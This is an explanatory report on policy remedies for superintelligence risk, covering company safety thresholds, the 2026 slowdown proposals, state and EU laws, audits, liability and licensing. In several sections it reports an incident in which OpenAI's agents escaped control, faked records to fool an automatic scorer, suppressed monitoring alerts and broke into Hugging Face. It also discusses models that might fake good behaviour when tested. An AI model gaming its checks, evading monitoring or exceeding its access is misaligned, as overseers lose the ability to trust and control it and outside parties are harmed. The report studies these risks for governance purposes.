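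Historical comparison starts from what happened in similar cases. In the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms, which Jewell and Cherp use, taking an "inside view" means examining the obstacles to a particular plan, while taking an "outside view" means ignoring most of the details and looking at how often comparable plans succeeded. For example, researchers have judged plans to capture carbon dioxide by how quickly power plants installed equipment to remove sulfur. Critics object that it's often unclear from the record why something happened, and that the future will differ from the past. Jewell and Cherp reply that strong policies, falling costs and resistance from threatened industries also affected past results. Anyone who expects a different result has to explain why these forces will combine differently next time.

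How promising a remedy for superintelligence seems depends heavily on the past case it is compared with. A halt to development looks more promising when compared with nuclear arms control than with attempts to stop people from copying music. History can help in judging whether governments would adopt a rule and whether companies would obey it, but it offers no case in which a rule restrained a superintelligent system.

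In a simulation exercise, people play officials and executives responding to an invented crisis. This can expose practical gaps, such as a regulator who does not know whom to call or an order that two agencies each expect the other to give. The exercises are a poor guide to how likely an outcome is, because the designers choose the crisis and the players have no jobs or money at stake. Computer models have similar limits. Climate modelers have produced more than 1,200 scenarios, many of which show how the world could meet a temperature target. Jewell and Cherp note that the models often leave out public opposition and resistance from established industries, and that most of the scenarios were not meant as predictions.

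Asking forecasters for the probability of a harm with and without a remedy gives a direct estimate of the remedy's effectiveness. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that the experts' estimates fell back close to the original level if AI models had safeguards and orders for synthetic genetic material had to be screened.

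Such estimates are hard to check, since a year without an epidemic is consistent with both 0.3 and 1.5 percent. Researchers can check predictions about events that are closer and more frequent. For example, participants in one study predicted the result of a randomized trial of whether language models helped people with laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record, did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology, so knowledge of a subject does not guarantee skill at prediction. A good record on questions like these is some reason to trust a forecaster about superintelligence, but the questions are very different, and no one could confirm a correct prediction of human extinction afterward.

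Expert surveys cover more remedies than forecasting studies usually can, but their answers depend on who takes part and what the organizers ask. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people to a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and usually see the group's answers in between. Twenty-nine responded, few of them from industry. In another Delphi study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), participants became more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures as the rounds went on. They may have learned from one another's reasons or merely moved toward the group's view. Either way, agreement shows what the experts believe, and is only as reliable as their grounds for believing it.

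Cost-benefit analysis measures the gains and losses from a remedy in the same unit, usually money. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain AI abilities might raise the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 percent to 1 percent. That would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. A safeguard that removed the whole increase would be worth up to that much each year. These figures imply a value of about $8 million per life. At that value, lowering the chance of human extinction by one in a million would be worth about $67 billion, without counting future generations. The result depends almost entirely on how much a remedy would lower that chance.

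Cost-benefit analysis also ignores who pays, even though that often decides whether a measure passes. Jewell and Cherp cite research which found that the highest carbon tax Americans would tolerate was about a hundredth of the damage that carbon does, so the tax economists would consider ideal had no prospect of adoption. Zeckhauser shows how the spread of costs can matter more than their total. Suppose a company will lobby hard against a bill only if it expects to lose $100,000 or more. If a bill will cost one named company $200,000, that company will lobby hard against it. If three companies each face a one-in-three chance of that same loss, each expects to lose about $67,000, so none of them will.

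### Can a low estimate make itself true?

Judgments about whether a remedy is feasible can affect whether it is adopted. If every government believes a treaty is impossible, none will try to negotiate one, and the belief will appear correct. In the invented example, if pessimism cut the chance that governments seriously try from 20 percent to 5 percent, the ban's chance of adoption would fall from 10 percent to 2.5 percent, even though the ban would be no harder to achieve.

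Southwood warns that people often call a proposal "infeasible" to take it off the agenda before anyone has discussed its merits. They also misapply the word in predictable ways, calling something infeasible because it is unlikely, because they think it is wrong, or because they have a different version in mind. For example, a carbon-neutral economy may seem impossible to someone who is imagining one without higher fuel prices. Similarly, someone might dismiss a ban on superintelligence because a ban on all AI would be hopeless. Lawford-Smith notes that a few centuries ago people could have asked whether ending slavery was feasible.

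Shocks can quickly change whether a remedy is feasible. Oil spills in late 1969 prompted Congress to make petroleum companies pay for the damage they cause, despite concerted industry opposition. Romanosky and colleagues consulted their experts in early 2025, well over a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so the experts' pessimism may be out of date. But even after the attack, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

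The main reply to the self-fulfillment objection is that some limits remain no matter how many people change their minds. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, no law can guarantee that every copy will disappear. A research program that needs 15 years cannot help if superintelligence arrives in five. Other limits look just as firm but last only until people learn how to overcome them. Hamlin's example is space flight, which the laws of physics allowed but nobody could achieve in the early twentieth century. The guarantee of safety that Aguirre wants from developers may face a limit of this kind, since no vote can produce it today but research might eventually do so.

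Optimism can also mislead. Many climate scenarios relied on technologies that remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Critics whom Jewell and Cherp cite complain that merely including these technologies made them seem feasible before anyone had established who would build or pay for them. Similarly, a campaign for a treaty can make governments more willing to sign, but inspectors would still need a way to find hidden data centers.

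## Can AI companies restrain themselves?

Voluntary restraint is the quickest remedy to adopt, because the companies that build the most capable AI could slow down without waiting for a law or a treaty. But a company may not keep to it once it becomes expensive.

### How a company safety policy works

Several frontier developers have published safety policies that follow the same steps. Each company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model crosses one of these thresholds, the company promises to add safeguards or stop until it has them. OpenAI calls its highest tier of risk "critical". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, OpenAI has pledged to pause development at that level until it can build better controls.

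The company itself writes the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. So a policy can fail because a threshold is vague, a test misses something, or the company reads an unclear result in its own favor.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold meant to give early warning of recursive self-improvement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

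1. Anthropic observes or expects its AI to improve twice as fast as it ever did, over a sustained period, before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The likely cause is AI doing the research, and not, for example, faster growth in computing power.

No test of a single model can establish either condition. Anthropic has to estimate how fast its models used to improve, how fast they improve now, and how much of the difference comes from AI.

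In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version of the same document, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a true figure above 2 "seems plausible". METR, which read both versions, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold of 2.

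METR also carried out a longer study, in which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models. METR's main published evidence is an index of model capability, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the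 evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that progress on messier work may be slower.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If growth in computing power does not speed up, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

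speed of discovery ∝ √(research work × computing for experiments)

so researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work (2² to 3²) with the same computing power. Because each improvement is harder to find than the last, Cotra puts the boost needed today at about ten times, while stressing that this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times.

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR found no bottleneck that would keep research from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding, which is especially important for predicting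 what comes next, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety concern, since publishing ways to do research faster would speed up the race. But a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same, and outsiders cannot tell which motive lay behind any particular deletion.

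Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expected progress and overall pace, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because the filing was about where the research is heading and the earlier statement was about a single model. Anthropic did not halt development. Later that month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that stopping or pausing AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

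### The slowdown proposals of 2026

However, Amodei and other executives support "pacing the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the phrase to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. The companies use it to mean a slowdown rather than a pause.

In June, Anthropic asked AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. The slowdown would require agreement from competitors around the world and some means of enforcement. Anthropic had filed to go public only days before. Critics have long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming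 Voters* (2026).

In late July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down, not a pause.

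OpenAI followed in September with a post by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessments, incident reports and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. OpenAI was also willing to work with other developers whether or not the government helped. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, added that AI should advance more slowly "than it otherwise could", because monitoring and safety checks take time and money.

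The most detailed plan came a few days later from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

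1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access".
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models are capable enough to be worth studying. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

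Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, proposed principles for a law and announced steps that Anthropic would take on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company is also delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, rather than 14.

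In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 12 weeks, far less than the year or two Amodei wants. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. These figures are upper limits, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

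Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a coordinated slowdown, even though Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement. ABC News describes some technology leaders as "bristling" at the suggestion that their companies cannot ensure safety on their own. If they are right, a slowdown would delay useful products unnecessarily, but OpenAI's slow response to the warning signs before the July attack is a reason to doubt them.

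### What "employee-like access" would allow

Under Amodei's first step, a team from an organization such as METR would work inside the company, with desks, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

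Giving evaluators access is meant to reduce a company's control over what outsiders learn. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats this as a concession that a long report can be incomplete. Such access might have helped at OpenAI, where an evaluator with a duty to report incidents could have raised the alarm in May.

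Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, and Anthropic had begun working with them by November. METR's study gives some idea of what such evaluators can achieve. METR saw enough to contradict the impression left by Anthropic's August report, but Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence the public could read. Bank supervisors also have legal authority, whereas the evaluators in Amodei's plan could report a dangerous training run but could not stop it. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

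### Why one company gains little by stopping alone

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100 units of profit. If they develop AI at the same speed, each gets 50. If one slows down while the other races, the racer gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also risks a disaster that would hurt both. The expected loss to each company is 30 if both race, 20 if only one does, and nothing if both slow down. These numbers are invented. The table shows each company's profit minus its expected loss.

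| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 0, B: 60 |
| **A races** | A: 60, B: 0 | A: 20, B: 20 |

Company A does better by racing, whatever company B does. It gets 60 instead of 50 if B slows down, and 20 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 20, although each would have got 50 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

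The result changes if the companies think a disaster would be worse. Suppose the expected loss to each is 40 when one company races and 50 when both do. Company A would then prefer to slow down if B did the same, because racing alone would bring it only 40. It would still race if B raced. Each company therefore needs proof that the other is really slowing down, which embedded evaluators could supply. With the original numbers, proof is not enough, because A would race even if it knew that B had slowed down. A penalty of 25 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever B did, because racing would bring A 35 instead of 60 if B slowed down, and −5 instead of 20 if B raced. But companies cannot fine each other, so this remedy needs a government.

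Amodei argues that a careful company also attracts employees, a benefit that simple accounts of competition overlook. When new employees join because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the table, a company that slowed down alone would benefit only if its restraint attracted talent and customers worth more than 20 units. Small measures may meet that condition. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent on the news of its waiting period and training delay, so investors evidently did not expect them to cost much. A long halt would be less likely to meet it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to limit.

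An agreement among AI companies to slow down could violate American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. It could resemble a cartel's deal to limit output, because customers would get worse products while each company would be safe from being overtaken. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition among its members would endanger the public. Shared testing standards are easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, and a company may always slow down on its own. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could permit such agreements or require a slowdown itself, though a required slowdown would no longer be voluntary restraint.

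### Have companies kept their promises?

The promise to stop may have been tested once, and the result is unclear. Several outside experts told *Fortune* that the Hugging Face attack may have crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold, which would have obliged the company to pause development. By late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether the attack crossed that threshold. The company had deactivated and encrypted the research model involved, which is a real safeguard but not a general pause.

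Anthropic has a mixed record on assessing itself. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR criticized the survey's sample size and wording. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR found in the autumn. The public version of Anthropic's August report was more reassuring than the confidential version.

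But Anthropic gave METR the access that exposed these weaknesses, let it publish its criticism, and declared the threshold met although it could have kept disputing the numbers. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. So far, the companies have been better at giving outsiders access than at making large sacrifices in response to their findings.

### Should the companies write their own rules?

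Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and was about to sell shares, while telling investors of a possible market worth $30 trillion. Limiting the pace of development tends to favor the company in the lead. Amodei himself presents coordination as a way for developers to gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

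The companies' defenders can reply that nobody else knows enough. Developers' strongest models are often unreleased, and Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had sped up very little. The acceleration became clear once METR included internal models. Companies can also act faster than legislatures, which Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes as slow.

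This argument supports getting information from the companies, but only weakly supports letting them make the decisions. Banks know their own loans better than any regulator does, but governments still supervise them. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the evidence that the company withheld from the public. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) would have a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity decide how fast to develop AI, instead of companies or national governments. Its members would have no financial stake in the companies, but they would need the same inside evidence, and someone with the power to make the companies hand it over.

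## Would safety rules for developers pass, and would they help?

Safety rules let companies keep developing AI as long as they meet certain conditions. Unlike a company's own policy, which it can abandon when following it becomes expensive, a law binds both the company and its competitors. The lightest rules require developers to disclose what they are doing. Heavier ones require them to submit to outside audits, pay for the harm they cause, or satisfy a regulator before releasing a model. So far, legislatures have mostly passed light rules.

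### Disclosure and incident reporting

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of their requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, these companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, reduce them and secure their model weights. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about "critical safety incidents".

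California also requires large developers to send its emergency services office regular assessments of the risks from using their own models internally, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. This may be the law's most useful requirement for preventing loss of control, because a system can escape control before its release. The main model in the July attack on Hugging Face was for internal use only.

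Disclosure can lower the risk in two ways. A company that has published its plans can get into trouble for ignoring them, and officials who hear about one company's near miss can warn the others. The second benefit depends on what counts as an incident. Under the state laws, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The July attack injured nobody, so it would qualify only under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk. The agents faked records to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could disagree about whether that meets the clause. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would remove the doubt by counting any loss of control of a frontier model.

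Companies can also obey a disclosure law without disclosing much. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with SB 53 by describing its safety practices briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. An early dispute over the law concerned whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that the company had broken the law by releasing a new coding model. OpenAI disputes the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

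The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, including assessing and reducing risks if a model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The EU could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, but the duties on general-purpose models remain in force.

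| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP for the strictest duties |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Not required by the Act itself |
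| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, while a single Californian fine of $1 million is 0.005 percent of revenue. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the Californian fine.

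The EU's AI Office began enforcement by sending developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, had wanted the office to be more active. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reports that he complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog.

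### Outside audits

Audits are meant to keep companies from being the final judges of their own safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation. Legislators removed the requirement from both bills, in New York after fierce opposition. Illinois legislators kept it in SB 315, which they passed in 2026.

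Bullock doubts that the Illinois audits will work, because AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who asks hard questions may lose the client to a more lenient one. The law requires "demonstrated competence" of auditors but gives no state agency explicit power to define it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, having the government rate them, and assigning the best ones to companies at random. Evaluators would also say publicly whether a company's redactions were justified.

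The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would create a national audit system. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and repeat the audit every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would license the auditors and could order extra audits after an incident. CAISI would get $100 million a year. Bullock found a serious gap in the draft, which would punish a company for failing to hire an auditor but might not require it to act if the auditor found its safeguards inadequate.

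The sponsors turned this part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

An audit every six months would probably have missed the attack, since OpenAI's agents went from exchanging messages to breaking into Hugging Face in about two months. But an auditor could have found beforehand that the test environment was not properly sealed, or that nobody was responsible for acting on warnings. There may not be enough qualified auditors, however. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's own proposal for outside assessment and concludes that most of what the system needs "has yet to be built".

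### Liability

Liability makes a developer answer in court for harm it has caused. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on general laws against unfair or fraudulent business practices and against public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with rights the whole community shares. Under the first, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety.

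Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, the penalty would be about $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which could make the penalty much larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

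The suit could matter more for the information it uncovers and the conduct it forbids than for the fines. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 incidents, according to the complaint, and the rest came out because investigators could demand answers. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI works. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

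Bonta sued four months after the attack, which was soon enough because the harm was limited and OpenAI, Hugging Face and the court all still existed. After human extinction there would be nobody to sue or compensate. Lawsuits also become a weaker deterrent in much smaller disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could spend $2 billion on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The safeguard would prevent $10 billion in expected damage, but it would reduce the company's expected liability by at most $500 million, which is less than the safeguard costs.

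Benefit to society: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

Benefit to the company: 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

The safeguard is well worth buying for society, but a company that cared only about its own losses would not buy it. Lawmakers can narrow this gap by penalizing near misses, because a company can afford those penalties and learn from its mistakes. California's suit tests that approach. The approach offers little protection if a catastrophe happens without smaller failures first.

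### Licensing and the power to block a release

A licensing rule aims to prevent harm by forbidding a company to release a model until the company has met the government's conditions. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Hawley introduced in the Senate with Blumenthal's support, would have the Department of Energy set up a testing program within 90 days. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released an advanced model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

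The bill is limited because it makes companies take the tests but does not forbid them to release a model that does badly. The department would report the results to Congress and recommend permanent rules, which might include licensing or even nationalization. In the meantime, the government would learn a lot about the models, including whether they deceive their operators or could escape human control.

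In June 2026 Amodei argued that regulators should have the power to block AI models. He had favored disclosure laws in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and rules written too early might have missed them. By 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. He considered the clearest evidence to be Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

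Anthropic's framework, published with the essay, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. It would work as follows:

1. The developer tests its models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It publishes a risk report at least every six months.
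2. An independent evaluator sees the unredacted report and the company's most capable models, and publishes a review.
3. A government agency checks that both did their work properly, and whether either found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.
4. If there is a violation, the agency can seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

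Anthropic offers several ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. One would require the agency to persuade a court before acting, except in an emergency. Another would bar it from acting on its own opinion of a model's danger. The second would protect companies from political favoritism, but it would make the system depend on the quality of the evaluators, because the agency could not act if the developer and a lenient evaluator both called a dangerous model safe.

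A release rule also leaves a company free to use a dangerous model internally. It would not have stopped the July attack, and it would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build a more capable one. But blocking the release of a model's weights would prevent a permanent mistake, because public weights can't be recalled. The rule would also give companies less reason to build models they doubt they could sell. Preventing loss of control inside a laboratory would also require rules on training and internal use. Amodei accepts that stricter measures may become necessary if AI comes to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further.

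### Washington's resistance, and the fight over state laws

States have passed safety rules mostly when the rules were mild. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. CSIS finds that elsewhere, too, the strictest bills failed and those that passed largely wrote existing industry practice into law. Expert panels have also given mandatory measures low ratings.

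The Trump administration opposes even the mild state laws. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 puts winning the AI race, especially against China, ahead of regulation, and recommends limiting federal AI funding for states with "onerous" AI rules. The same month, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December an executive order called for a single national framework to replace differing state rules, set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and again threatened states' funding.

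This position softened in April 2026 because of Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials considered requiring a government review before companies could release the most capable models, but the executive order that followed in June only invited companies to take part. Five companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

Then, on June 12, the administration used export-control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its model Fable 5. In practice, this withdrew the model from the public, so Bullock calls it a de facto licensing regime. The government had no procedure for such a decision and gave Anthropic no formal chance to contest it. The episode weakens the claim that Americans can choose between government control of AI releases and no control. An administration that opposes licensing on principle may still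 block a model that alarms it, and companies might prefer clear rules.

Congress could settle the matter with a national law that preempts, or overrides, the state ones. The override is the administration's main reason for wanting a federal law, and one of the main reasons others oppose it. The June draft would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No court has interpreted that phrase in a preemption law, and Bullock feared it would override more than the state safety laws the draft was meant to replace. He considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrowing the override. The FRONTIER Act narrows it. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill sets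 one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. Anthropic says Congress should override state safety laws only with something at least as strong as its own framework.

In September, senators were also negotiating a draft bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophe, override state laws, and let the government block some releases, subject to appeal in federal court. The negotiators include the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a senior Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, which gives this draft better prospects than most. But Ted Cruz, whose committee would handle it, described the subject as biological and nuclear threats, and a law limited to those would do little about loss of control. Congress has not yet passed any of these bills.

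### Objections to regulation

**Tests miss dangers.** Nobody has a test that reliably shows whether a model will stay under control, and a capable model might behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. An imperfect test is still useful. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test catches 60 percent of the dangerous ones and passes every safe one. A model that passes then has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous (0.02 ÷ 0.97), down from 5 percent. But if dangerous models can recognize the test and fake good behavior, passing it is no evidence of safety and may give false confidence. This worry is plausible because, according to Bonta's complaint, agents at OpenAI suppressed monitoring alerts. Rules that also require incident reports and monitoring after release depend less on any one test.

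**Rules favor large firms.** Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The accusation has some force, since a rich company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a rival that has just crossed the threshold. High thresholds protect the smallest companies, and Anthropic's proposal would exempt a startup that earned and spent little on AI. So far, industry influence seems to weaken rules more often than it tightens them. Legislators dropped the audit requirements in California and New York, and the newer state bills no longer include full shutdown.

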